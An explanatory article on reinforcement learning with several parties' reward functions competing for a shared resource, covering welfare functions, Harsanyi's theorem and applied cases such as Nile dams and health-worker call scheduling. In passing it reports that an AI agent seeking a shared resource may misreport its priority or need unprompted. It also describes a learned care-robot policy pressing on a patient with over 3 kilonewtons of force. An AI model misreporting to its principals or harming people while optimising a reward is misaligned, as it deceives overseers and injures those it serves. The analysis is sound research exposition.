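# Reward functions from several parties with private goals: how an AI's use of a shared, limited resource gets decided

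## Several reward functions and one limited pool

Reinforcement learning trains an AI by trial and error. The AI acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function. Textbooks usually describe one reward function, set by one person or organisation. In practice, an AI may have to serve several parties, each a person or organisation that states its own reward function, while drawing on the same limited resource for all of them, such as a river's water, a computing budget or health workers' hours.

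Ethiopia, Sudan and Egypt, for example, share the Nile. Ethiopia, where electricity access is only 27%, is counting on the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam for power and economic growth. Egypt, downstream, depends on the High Aswan Dam and fears that the new dam will reduce the flow to its fields and turbines. Sudan also opposed the Ethiopian dam at first. It now accepts that the dam might reduce flooding, but still worries about its water supply. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) turns the dispute into a training environment. Once a month for 20 simulated years, an AI sets the percentage of water to release from each of four dams. Each time, it receives four separate rewards, based on Egypt's irrigation shortfall, Sudan's irrigation shortfall, whether the water at Aswan stays high enough to generate power, and Ethiopia's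 hydropower.

### States, actions, policies and returns

Researchers model such problems as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S (the situations the AI can be in), a set of actions A (the things it can do), and a transition rule P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. In the Nile model, a state is five numbers (the water stored behind each of the four dams, and the month) and an action is four percentages.

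A reward function R(s, a) assigns a number to every pair of state and action. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) describes a version with several parties, who share the states, the actions and the transition rule, but each party i has its own reward function Rᵢ. So the parties agree about how the river behaves and differ only over what they want from it. The problem is harder when they also hold different beliefs about the river.

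A policy, written π, is the AI's rule for choosing: π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The return is what a party gets out of a policy over time. One way to compute it is as the average reward per step over an endless run:

Jᵢ(π) = lim n→∞ (1/n) · E[ Rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + … + Rᵢ(sₙ, aₙ) ]

The E stands for expected value, since both the policy and the river involve chance. The other common definition of Jᵢ discounts later rewards, multiplying each reward by γ (gamma), a number below 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. On either definition, party i prefers policy π to policy π′ exactly when Jᵢ(π) is larger than Jᵢ(π′).

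Reward numbers have no natural unit. If a party doubles every number in its reward function, or adds 5 to each, it still ranks all policies in the same order and would pick the same one if it were alone. An outsider therefore cannot recover the scale by watching the party's behaviour. But the scale matters for a group because, as Alamdari and colleagues point out, doubling one party's numbers can change which policy maximises the sum of everyone's rewards.

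### What makes a pool shared

In *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), the political economist Elinor Ostrom sorts goods by two properties: how much one person's use reduces what is left for others, and how hard it is to keep people out. Weather forecasts score low on the first, since any number of people can read one. A hamburger, the example in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), scores high on it, since whoever eats it leaves none for others. Fisheries, groundwater basins and irrigation systems score high on both properties, and economists call them common-pool resources.

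Here, a shared pool is any finite resource where what one party uses is no longer available to the others. Keeping people out may be hard, as with a river, or easy, as with computing time behind a password. Pools also differ in how they recover. A fish stock regrows from the fish that are left, while a daily allowance of computing credits refills at midnight regardless of the previous day's use.

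Parties can compete for a limited pool even when their goals are compatible. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) studies health programmes in which a planner can help at most K of N people at each step. Each person moves between a good state and a bad one independently of everyone else, so helping one person does not directly affect another. But if a health worker asks for priority for both low-income people and older people, help given to someone in only one of these groups does not benefit the other. The conflict comes entirely from the limit K, because the planner could grant both requests in full if K were as large as N.

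The loss can also fall on people nobody mentioned. In one test, Verma and colleagues examined a reward function that a language model had produced when asked to prioritise people with low incomes. Low-income people did better under it, but highly educated people did worse, though education was not part of the request.

### A reservoir with three claimants

In an invented example, a farm, a town and a wetland trust share a reservoir that holds 12 units of water at the start of every season, whatever happened the season before. In the table, x, y and z are the units each party receives, and "min" means the smaller of two numbers, so water beyond a party's limit adds nothing to its reward.

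| Party | Gain per unit | Most it can use | Reward function | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 3 | 8 units | 3 × min(x, 8) | 24 |
| Town | 2 | 6 units | 2 × min(y, 6) | 12 |
| Wetland trust | 1 | 10 units | 1 × min(z, 10) | 10 |

An action is a split of the water, (x, y, z), where x + y + z is at most 12. Together the parties can use 24 units, twice what the reservoir holds.

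Each party alone knows its own row. The farm knows that it gains 3 per unit up to 8 units, but neither the farm nor whoever operates the sluice knows whether the town's need is urgent or slight. A party's true row is its private goal. The row it gives the AI is its stated reward function, which doesn't have to match the true row.

### Three reasons why stated reward functions clash

Often the parties want different things. Even if the farm and the trust both describe their aims perfectly, there will still be only 12 units. Parties can also disagree about something other than quantity. In a case from *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), farmers below a dammed lake want it to fill through winter and spring so that it can release water in the irrigation season. People on the shore want the level to stay within a narrow range, because a full lake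 floods. Better measurement or franker talk would not resolve that conflict.

A mistake can also cause a clash. Suppose the town's engineer enters "2 per unit" and forgets the limit of 6. The stated reward function then keeps rewarding deliveries the town has no use for, and every wasted unit comes from the farm or the trust.

Even specialists working on a single goal often make mistakes of this kind. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. The reward function needed just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, but 53% of the experts wrote one whose best policy was not the behaviour they intended.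 For example, if the number for "hungry but not thirsty" is as high as the number for "fed and not thirsty", the agent does best by walking to the water and drinking for the rest of the run. Booth and colleagues trace many of the errors to experts rating how good each moment was, while the learning algorithm adds up rewards over the whole run.

Feedback seems to help people tune reward functions. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Five saw the returns that their weights gave to pairs of recorded landings. The other six also saw a score for how closely their weights' ranking of those landings matched a domain expert's. Agents trained on the first group's final weights landed on the pad 20% of the time, compared with 63% for the second group.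 The size of this gap is very uncertain because the groups were small and each had a standard error of nearly 20 percentage points.

The problem remains when a language model writes the reward function. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) is one of several projects that have models translate officials' wishes into reward functions. It gives "prioritize older individuals" as a typical wish, which doesn't specify how old or how much priority. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which a language model writes reward code, trains an agent on it and revises the code. One resulting policy controlled a simulated care robot that scratches a patient's itch. It scored well on the benchmark's own reward function, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

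A party may also misreport its private goal to get a better result. The trust, which gains 1 per unit, might state 4 to try to move ahead of the farm. In *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, Shelton imagines a home entertainment system that picks programmes for whoever is in the room, and each resident has a dial to reward it. He expects that residents who know the dial trains the system will use it to steer the system towards their own tastes.

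A stated 4 per unit from the trust could mean that the wetland is worth that much, that someone mistyped, or that the trust is inflating its claim, and the AI receives the same input in each case. Mistakes and misreporting need different remedies. A party that has made a mistake will welcome a correction, while a party that is misreporting will resist one and stop only if the rules make honesty serve its interests. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an AI should treat a stated reward function as an observation about what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. This is sensible for honest mistakes, but it gives less protection against a party that chooses its statement by anticipating how the AI will interpret it.

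### One shared agent, or one delegate for each party

Parties that share a pool can use AI in two ways. They can use a shared agent, which takes in all their reward functions and acts for all of them. Shelton's entertainment system is a shared agent, and so is the AI in the Nile model, where one policy controls every dam. Or each party can have a delegate, an AI that acts only for that party, alongside the other parties' delegates.

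One AI could run all four dams in the Nile model, or three national delegates could each run their own country's dams. The second arrangement would be closer to the politics, since the Renaissance Dam is Ethiopian, the High Aswan Dam is Egyptian, and the two smaller dams, Roseires and Sennar, are in Sudan.

With several delegates, the next state depends on what all of them do together, and each delegate has its own reward function to maximise. Researchers call this a Markov game. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used one to study groups of agents that each learn independently while drawing on a common resource. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, give a business example in which a team of AI agents shares a fixed daily allowance of credits for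 a software service. Each agent spends freely whenever that advances its own task, the credits run out well before the reset, and every task stalls, including those of the agents that spent little.

Parties that share one agent compete through what they tell it, while delegates compete through how much of the resource they take and what they tell each other. Reid and colleagues note that an agent seeking a shared resource may misreport its priority or need even if its party never asked it to.

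Either way, some of the facts are usually hidden.

- **Goals.** A shared agent sees stated reward functions, never private goals. In the model of Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a robot acts for several people whose payoffs it does not know at the start, and has to learn them from choices those people make. A delegate starts with its own party's reward function and can only infer the others'.
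- **The size of the pool.** An AI that runs the whole reservoir can normally measure it, though the parties may have to trust its figure. Delegates may each see only a corner. In the river network of *MARLIN* (2025), every reservoir's controller observes only local conditions, and errors grow as they pass through the network.
- **Actions.** One shared agent can keep one record of who received what. Between organisations, as Reid and colleagues describe, logs and monitoring stay on each organisation's own side of the boundary unless the parties build something to join them. A party that finds the pool low may then have no way to tell whether a neighbour overdrew or the rains failed.

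### Nash equilibrium and Pareto-optimality

Two ideas from economics and game theory help to judge whether the outcome of either arrangement is stable when everyone looks after their own interest, and whether it is wasteful.

Suppose two villages share a pond with 8 tonnes of fish. This year each village takes either 2 tonnes or 4. Whatever remains grows by half, and next year the villages divide it equally. If both take 2, 4 tonnes remain and grow to 6, so each village ends with 2 + 3 = 5. If A takes 4 while B takes 2, only 2 tonnes remain and grow to 3, so A ends with 5.5 and B with 3.5. If both take 4, the pond is empty and each ends with 4. The table lists A's total first.

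| | B takes 2 | B takes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes 2** | 5, 5 | 3.5, 5.5 |
| **A takes 4** | 5.5, 3.5 | 4, 4 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. Village A does better taking 4 than 2, whether B takes 2 (5.5 against 5) or 4 (4 against 3.5). The same is true for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to take 4. This happens because a tonne left in the water becomes 1.5 tonnes next year, but the village that left it gets only half of that, 0.75, which is less than the tonne it could have had at once.

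An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no other outcome makes one party better off without making another worse off. The equilibrium is not Pareto-optimal, since both villages would be better off at 5 each. The three other outcomes are, including the two lopsided ones, because Pareto-optimality rules out waste but does not require fairness. Moving from 5.5 and 3.5 to 5 and 5, for example, would leave village A with half a tonne less.

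Both definitions also apply to AI policies, with returns in place of tonnes. A policy π is Pareto-optimal if no other policy gives every party at least the return it has under π and gives some party more. For delegates, the choices in a Nash equilibrium are what each one takes from the pool. For a shared agent, the choices are the reward functions the parties report, and an equilibrium may well consist of misreports.

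Pareto-optimality seldom leaves only one policy. The most successful method that Osika and colleagues tried on the Nile, a search procedure from water engineering, returned an average of 327 policies, none of which beat another on all four rewards. To choose among them, someone has to decide how to weigh a gain for Ethiopia's turbines against a loss on Egypt's fields.

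## Adding the reward functions together

The simplest way to build a shared agent is to multiply each party's stated reward function by a weight, add the results, and train the agent on the total:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₙRₙ(s, a)

The total is an ordinary reward function, so standard training methods work on it unchanged. A policy's return on the total is the weighted sum of its returns for each party, w₁J₁(π) + … + wₙJₙ(π), as long as all parties measure their returns alike (with the same γ, if they use discounting). The weights set how much of one party's return the agent will trade for another's. If the farm's weight is 1 and the town's is 2, the agent will give up as much as 2 points of the farm's return to gain 1 point for the town.

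### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under three premises about choices involving risk, a weighted sum is the only way to combine several parties' preferences. Researchers who want AI to serve many people often appeal to his theorem, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which criticises the approach. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) restates the theorem for agents that maximise reward.

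One premise is that each party ranks its options consistently. The options are policies and lotteries over policies, such as a coin toss that decides which of two policies the agent will run. "Consistently" means that the ranking obeys four axioms, which come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

- Asymmetry: a party that prefers p to q does not also prefer q to p.
- Negative transitivity: a party that doesn't prefer p to q, and doesn't prefer q to r, doesn't prefer p to r either.
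- Independence: a party that prefers p to q also prefers a 30% chance of p to a 30% chance of q, if the other 70% leads to the same r in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
- Continuity: if a party prefers p to q and q to r, then some lottery between p and r is better than q, and some other lottery between them is worse.

A party that obeys these axioms behaves as if it gave every policy a number Vᵢ and compared lotteries by the expected value of Vᵢ. Parties that judge policies by their returns already do this, with Vᵢ = Jᵢ.

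Harsanyi also requires the shared agent's own ranking to obey the four axioms. His remaining premise, Pareto indifference, connects the agent to the parties: if every party is indifferent between two options, so is the agent. It follows that the agent's value for any option p must have the form

V(p) = c + w₁V₁(p) + … + wₙVₙ(p)

where c and the weights are fixed numbers.

The reservoir example shows why. Pareto indifference requires the agent to value two policies equally if they give every party the same return, so the value it assigns a policy can depend only on the parties' returns. Suppose one policy gives the farm, the town and the trust returns of 24, 8 and 0, and another gives them 0, 4 and 10. Tossing a coin to choose between them gives expected returns of 12, 6 and 5, halfway between the two policies' returns. Because the agent obeys the axioms, its value for the coin toss must also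 be halfway between its values for the two policies. Only a weighted sum of the returns plus a constant has this property for every pair of policies and every lottery between them.

Pitis chose the premise of Pareto indifference partly because it allows negative weights, which let an agent oppose the wishes of, say, a sociopath. Ruling out negative weights requires a further premise, that the agent prefers whatever all the parties prefer. The weights also cannot depend on the state, so an agent that satisfies the premises can't give the wetland more weight in a drought than in a wet year. The trust could still report a reward function that rises faster in a drought.

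Harsanyi assumed that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) works out how an agent's priorities should shift over time when the parties' predictions differ.

People have long disputed what the theorem means ethically. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) cites the economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark, among others. They object that the numbers Vᵢ describe how a party chooses between gambles and need not measure how well off it is. Someone who accepts every premise may therefore have to maximise a weighted sum of these numbers without being committed to maximising total well-being.

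### Weights and units

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the parties' weights or define equal weights. *Measure of Morality* (2025) explains that the axioms fix neither the unit nor the zero point of Vᵢ, so its scale is arbitrary, like that of any reward function. Doubling a party's numbers and halving its weight leaves the total unchanged. Giving every party a weight of 1 therefore has no definite meaning until the parties share a unit.

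In the reservoir example, a plain sum with all weights at 1 sends water first to whoever gains most per unit. The farm gains 3, the town 2 and the trust 1, so the farm gets its full 8 units and the town gets the remaining 4. If the town doubles its numbers, perhaps because its engineer counts in half-points, its gain becomes 4 per unit, so it gets its full 6 units and the farm gets the other 6. The joint policy has moved 2 units from the farm to the town, even though the town's preferences haven't changed and it would still take exactly 6 units if it had the reservoir to itself.

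Alamdari and colleagues note that economists and moral philosophers have long been sceptical of comparing utility between people. One common remedy is to rescale every party's returns so that its worst policy scores 0 and its best scores 1. Doubling a party's rewards then has no effect, but rescaling also treats every party's full range as equally important, even if one party could lose its drinking water and another only a little convenience.

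Rescaling also makes the outcome depend on the size of the pool. If the reservoir held only 6 units, each party could use all of it, and the largest possible gains would be 18, 12 and 6. After rescaling, one unit of water would be worth 1/6 to every party, so the agent would value every split equally. With 12 units, as shown below, it clearly prefers one split. Alamdari and colleagues prefer to avoid scales and use only each party's ranking of policies, as in a vote.

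Parties could also negotiate the weights or leave them to a regulator, but either way somebody has to make a judgement. In *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a review of medical applications, Zhao (2026) recommends testing how much the policy changes when the weights do. If small changes in the weights lead to very different policies, Zhao argues, the researchers have found a problem with their specification and should not declare a winner. Zhao also warns against expressing a firm medical prohibition as a large negative reward, because an agent that maximises a sum can violate the prohibition if it gains enough reward elsewhere.

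### Four ways to split the reservoir

A weighted sum is one kind of welfare function. The results below compare a plain sum with three alternatives, assuming that the farm, the town and the trust all report their true rows. A party that knows which rule is in use can often do better by misreporting.

**Plain sum.** As above, the farm gets 8 units, the town 4 and the trust none. Their returns are 24, 8 and 0.

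**Rescaling before summing** divides each party's reward by its largest possible gain, which is 24 for the farm, 12 for the town and 10 for the trust. A unit of water is now worth 3/24 = 0.125 to the farm, 2/12 ≈ 0.167 to the town and 1/10 = 0.1 to the trust. The sum is largest when the town gets 6 units, the farm gets the other 6 and the trust again gets none.

**Worst-off party.** Here the agent makes the lowest return as high as possible. If one party has a lower return than the others, moving a little water to it raises the minimum, so the agent keeps going until all three returns are equal. Call the common return r. The farm needs r/3 units to reach it, the town r/2 and the trust r. These must add up to 12:

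r/3 + r/2 + r = 12, so r = 72/11 ≈ 6.5

The farm gets about 2.2 units, the town 3.3 and the trust 6.5.

The agent maximises the **product** of the three rewards, 3x × 2y × z = 6xyz, which economists call Nash welfare. Because x, y and z have a fixed total, their product is largest when they are equal, so each party gets 4 units.

| Rule | Water (farm, town, trust) | Returns | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
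| Plain sum | 8, 4, 0 | 24, 8, 0 | 32 |
| Sum after rescaling | 6, 6, 0 | 18, 12, 0 | 30 |
| Product | 4, 4, 4 | 12, 8, 4 | 24 |
| Worst-off party | 2.2, 3.3, 6.5 | 6.5, 6.5, 6.5 | 19.6 |

All four splits are Pareto-optimal, because each uses all the water and gives nobody more than it can use. The trust gets nothing under either sum because each invented party gains the same amount from every unit up to its limit, so an agent maximising a sum gives one party all it can use before giving any to the next. Weights of 1/3, 1/2 and 1 would make a unit equally valuable whichever party got it, but then every split within the limits would tie, including the even one. If the first units of water mattered more to each party than later ones, as they often do in practice, a sum would spread the water more widely.

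The rules also respond differently when a party changes the scale of its rewards. If the town doubles its numbers, the product becomes 12xyz, which is still largest at 4 units each. Under the worst-off rule, the town's share falls from 3.3 units to 1.9, because it now appears to need less water to reach any given return. The product rule does depend on where each party sets its zero. If the town also counts 6 points it already gets from its own wells, the agent maximises 3x × (2y + 6) × z, and the best split becomes 5, 2 and 5.

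### A family of rules between the sum and the worst-off

A single formula covers the sum, the product and the worst-off rule. The generalised p-mean of N positive returns x₁, …, x_N is

f(x, p) = ( (x₁ᵖ + … + x_Nᵖ) / N )^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks policies in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0, the formula approaches the Nth root of the product, and as p falls towards −∞ it approaches the smallest return. The lower p is, the more a gain for a badly-off party counts. In the reservoir, water moves steadily from the farm to the trust:

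| p | Farm | Town | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| −∞ | 2.2 | 3.3 | 6.5 |

In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) point out that p-means are the only welfare functions that satisfy a set of standard axioms. The axioms require, for example, that raising one party's return never lowers the score, that swapping two parties' returns does not change it, and that multiplying everyone's returns by the same number does not change how the options rank. The axioms do not determine the value of p, and Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can produce a very different policy.

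They give decision-makers a short list of policies such that, for every p from −∞ to 1, at least one policy on the list achieves at least a fraction α of the best possible score. The algorithm starts with the best policy for a very low p and searches for the highest p at which that policy is still good enough. It then adds the best policy for the new p and repeats until it reaches p = 1. In the reservoir with α = 0.6, the even split would be enough by itself, because it achieves 75% of the best possible score at p = 1, 61% at p = −∞, and more than 61% everywhere in between.

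The other p-means are harder to train on than a sum. For example, an agent can't maximise the product of the parties' total returns by multiplying their rewards at each step and adding up the results, because that gives a different quantity. Kim and colleagues note that finding the best policy requires specialised algorithms.

### Fair on average, or fair in every run

When outcomes depend on chance, "maximise the worst-off party's return" can mean two things. Suppose a water tanker can either deliver 10 units to one of two villages, chosen by coin toss, or take a longer route to serve both, losing 2 units on the way and delivering 4 to each.

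One can first average each village's deliveries over many runs and then apply the welfare function, a criterion researchers call scalarised expected returns. With the coin toss, each village gets 5 units on average, so the minimum is 5 and the toss beats the shared delivery, which scores 4. One can also apply the welfare function to each run and then average the scores, which researchers call expected scalarised returns. One village gets nothing in every run of the coin toss, so the toss scores 0 and the shared delivery wins. If the welfare function is a plain sum, the order of averaging and applying it makes no difference.

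Kim and colleagues recommend averaging first if the policy will run many times and rewards accumulate, and scoring each run separately if the result of a single run matters. A village that loses today's toss will probably win one soon if the tanker comes every day, but if the tanker comes only once in a drought, having had an equal chance of water does little to help the village that loses.

Each version violates one of the requirements behind the weighted sum. Averaging first gives a score of 0 to sending the tanker to village A for certain, and the same to sending it to village B, but a score of 5 to a coin toss between the two, which violates the independence axiom. Scoring each run separately makes the agent choose the shared delivery, although both villages would prefer the toss, which gives each of them an expected 5 units.

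The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case in 1967 to argue against Harsanyi. A sum with equal weights gives the same score to tossing a coin as to always sending the tanker to village A, though only the toss gives both villages a chance. Diamond thought a fair society should prefer the toss, and therefore that the agent should not have to obey the independence axiom.

### When the conflict comes from a mistake

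So far the parties have wanted different things. A different approach makes sense if two reward functions are meant to describe the same goal but conflict because at least one of them describes it wrongly.

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. Two algorithms, one learning from her words and the other from her behaviour, would reach conflicting conclusions about which she prefers, each with high confidence. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but keep giving in to temptation. At least one algorithm relies on a bad assumption, but it isn't clear which.

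The textbook way to combine two pieces of evidence is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the probabilities that each source gives to its evidence under every hypothesis. This works badly if a source is confidently wrong. With invented numbers, suppose there are three hypotheses about what Alice wants:

| | Toast | Cake | Fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of her words | 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Probability of her behaviour | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
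| Product | 0.00009 | 0.00009 | 0.0004 |

If all three hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule now gives fruit a probability of 69%, though neither source rated it most likely. Fruit comes out ahead because each source gave it a low probability but gave the other source's answer a probability near zero.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues instead want the agent to become less certain, with a probability distribution over reward functions that meets four conditions. It should include every reward function made by taking some features' weights from one source and the rest from the other, in case each source is wrong about different features. It should also include the trade-offs that lie between the two sources. Where the sources lead to the same behaviour, most of the distribution should too, or else the agent would have to ask about everything. Finally, it should give similar probability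 to the behaviour each source recommends, so the agent keeps both options open.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues use a flight-booking example to show how their method differs from adding reward functions. Alice's assistant can book a flight for $1 that takes 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours or $9 for 1 hour. She says she wants the shortest flight, which gives a reward function of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour. Her past bookings suggest the reverse, −9 per dollar and −1 per hour. The stated preference leads to the $9 flight and the past bookings to the $1 flight. If the assistant adds the two reward functions, dollars and hours count equally, and it books the $2 flight without asking her. But each of the four flights is best under some trade-off between the two sources, including the $6 flight if an hour is worth $2 to her. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant keep all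 four as options and ask Alice before it books.

Their own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, takes behaviours falling between the two that the sources recommend and infers which reward functions would be compatible with them. In tests in a toy environment, they found that it balanced caution and usefulness well.

This treatment works only if there is one true reward function to find. Alice can say which one it is because she knows, or can decide, what she wants. If the assistant asked the farm and the wetland trust instead, each would repeat its own answer, and both would be right about their own goals. Alamdari and colleagues distinguish their work in the same way from an earlier method that treats each person's reward function as a noisy copy of a shared one.

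Applying the method to a real disagreement would also introduce weights that nobody chose. An agent that gives the farm's reward function a 70% chance of being the true one, and the trust's 30%, maximises 0.7 times the farm's reward plus 0.3 times the trust's. The weights in this sum are supposed to represent the probability that each party is correct. As the agent gathers evidence, it will try to push one of these probabilities towards 1, and it may eventually serve one party and ignore the other.

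### Choosing who gets a health worker's call

*Balancing Act*, by Verma and colleagues, tested several welfare functions on an applied problem involving conflicts over health workers' time. ARMMAN, a non-profit in India, sends pregnant women and new mothers automated weekly voice messages with health advice. Many stop listening, so health workers phone some of them each week. The simulations covered 2,100 mothers over 12 weeks, with 210 health workers' calls a week.

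Each mother is in the good state if she listens a lot that week and in the bad state otherwise. By default, the agent gets 1 point for every mother in the good state. To decide whom to call, it gives each mother a score called the Whittle index, which is the smallest bonus for not calling her that would make a call no longer worthwhile. The 210 mothers with the highest scores get calls. Doubling the reward for a low-income mother's good weeks doubles her score and moves her up the ranking.

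A language model can translate a request to prioritise both low-income and older mothers into a reward function in several plausible ways. One function gives a point for each good week a low-income mother has and a point for each good week an older mother has, so good weeks count twice for mothers in both groups. Another gives points only for the good weeks of mothers in both groups.

In an earlier system, the Decision-Language Model, a language model both wrote the candidate reward functions and chose among them. Verma and colleagues found that it sometimes favoured one group heavily, or chose a candidate when another was better for both groups. They kept the language model to write the candidates, 20 per request, but used a welfare function to choose among them. A simulator first estimates how well each candidate serves each part of the request, as a percentage change from the default policy,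 so that both groups are measured on a common scale. The welfare function, which can be the sum, the product or the worst-off rule, then selects a candidate.

They ran 12 two-part requests on 15 versions of the problem. The table gives average changes in engagement for the two groups, compared with the default policy. For example, they measured only the lowest or the highest bracket for income.

| Who chooses the reward function | Sum of the two changes | Smaller of the two changes |
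|---|---|---|
| Language model, single attempt | −0.9% | −7.3% |
| Decision-Language Model | 6.2% | −5.3% |
| Sum | 21.5% | 2.2% |
| Product | 20.6% | 2.1% |
| Worst-off | 11.5% | 2.1% |

All three welfare functions did better than the language model's own choices. Surprisingly, the worst-off rule, which is meant to help the group that gains less, did no better for that group than the sum did. This may be because the simulator's scores and the final measurements defined the groups differently. When Verma and colleagues counted the two most extreme brackets instead of one, the smaller of the two groups' changes was 0.3% under the worst-off rule and −1.2% under the sum. With three brackets, every method left the two groups' combined engagement below the default. The gains therefore depend heavily on defining terms such as "low income" narrowly.

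The sum rule's gain also depends on the quality of the scores. It fell from 21.5% to 8.7% when a language model's ratings of the candidates, from 1 to 5, replaced the simulator's scores. Verma and colleagues prove that, for any fraction α, if every score is between α and 1/α times its true value, the chosen candidate loses at most 1 − α² of the best possible welfare. With α = 0.9, the loss is at most 19%.

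They also tried to prevent harm to groups that the request did not mention. When they told the Decision-Language Model in words to leave other groups alone, the unintended shift, which measures how far engagement moved between groups, only fell from 0.30 to 0.28, and the gain for the requested groups disappeared. When they instead added this goal to the welfare function as another score, the shift fell from 0.32 to 0.10 and the requested groups gained slightly more than before.

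These results come from simulations. The researchers had real data on how mothers behave without a call, but too few calls to estimate the effect of calling reliably, so they generated those effects artificially. The competing "parties" were two wishes in one person's request, so the simulations did not include separate people who might misreport what they want. Verma and colleagues suggest that the method could take requests from several users, but they did not test this.

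Later projects improved other parts of the process. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* fine-tunes a small language model to write the reward functions, so a charity need not send sensitive data to an outside company. The training discourages the model from being confident where the preference data are ambiguous. Its best version scored 5,797 on human-designed reward functions without added noise, compared with 5,465 for standard fine-tuning and 6,073 for the Decision-Language Model, which used a much larger model. When asked to favour both young and elderly mothers, one version also added a bonus for mothers with little education, apparently as a stand-in for youth. *VORTEX* (2025) uses a language model to adjust rewards in rounds, and proves that the process reaches a Pareto-optimal balance between the original task and people's stated preferences. The proof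 does not determine which balance to choose. For the same health programme, Kim and colleagues produced a list of three policies with α = 0.6 and showed how each would affect mothers of different ages and levels of education.

ARMMAN's system has used the default reward function, a plain sum in which each mother's engagement counts the same. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system went into use in April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers, the group whose calls it scheduled had 32% less cumulative decline in engagement than a group that received no calls. Calling mothers in rotation reduced the decline by only 5%, which was not statistically significant. In a later trial with 9,000 mothers, training the system to predict behaviour accurately reduced the decline by 10%, while training it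 directly to make good choices about whom to call reduced it by 31%.

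## Giving each party equal control over the policy

A weighted sum compares one party's rewards with another's, although the numbers have no common unit. The alternative is to limit how far each party can move the AI's behaviour, without comparing their rewards. Shelton developed such a method for a shared agent in 2000. In his entertainment system, a resident who gives rewards twice as large as everyone else's should not get twice the control over what is on.

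### A budget of votes

Each party gets one unit of effort to spread over the situations the agent can meet. Party i puts a share αᵢ(s) of its effort into situation s, and its shares add up to 1. In each situation it also has a vote, vᵢ(s, a), which divides 100% among the available actions. The agent's policy is the average of the votes, weighted by effort:

π(a | s) = Σᵢ αᵢ(s) vᵢ(s, a) / Σᵢ αᵢ(s)

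Suppose the farm puts 0.6 of its effort into dry months and 0.4 into wet ones, and the town puts in 0.2 and 0.8. The farm has 0.6/0.8 = 75% of the control in dry months, but only 0.4/1.2 = 33% in wet ones.

The parties don't cast these votes themselves. They only reward the agent, and the algorithm works out how each of them would want to vote:

1. The agent follows a policy for a fixed number of steps and records the average reward from each party. Some of the time it follows a random policy instead, to see what else the parties might like.
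2. From these records it estimates each party's return for any policy. The estimate assumes that a party has one ideal policy and that its return falls as the agent's policy moves away from it, most steeply in the situations that matter most to that party.
3. Every party starts with votes that match its ideal policy. The algorithm computes each party's best response to the others' votes, replaces all the votes at once, and repeats until they settle. If the changes start to grow, it moves only halfway.
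4. The agent follows the resulting policy, and the cycle starts again.

Once the votes settle, they form a Nash equilibrium, judged by the estimated returns.

Shelton's agent stores the estimated ideal policies as well as the votes, because the votes may no longer reflect what the remaining parties want when one leaves. Suppose one party wants only action A and another wants an even mix of A and B. At the equilibrium, the first votes for A and the second for B, which produces the even mix. If the first party left and the second's vote stayed the same, the agent would always choose B, which neither party wanted. Instead, the agent recomputes the equilibrium from the stored ideals and keeps mixing A and B evenly.

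### Deliveries and one-way doors

Shelton tried the method on two small simulated problems. In the load-unload problem, an agent at a junction chooses among a loading point and three delivery points. It picks up cargo whenever it visits the loading point and drops it at the next delivery point it reaches. Each of three parties gives a reward of 1 for a delivery to its own point. The agent has no memory and can't observe whether it is carrying cargo, so it has to choose at random. A party on its own would want half the trips to go to the loading point and half to its delivery point.

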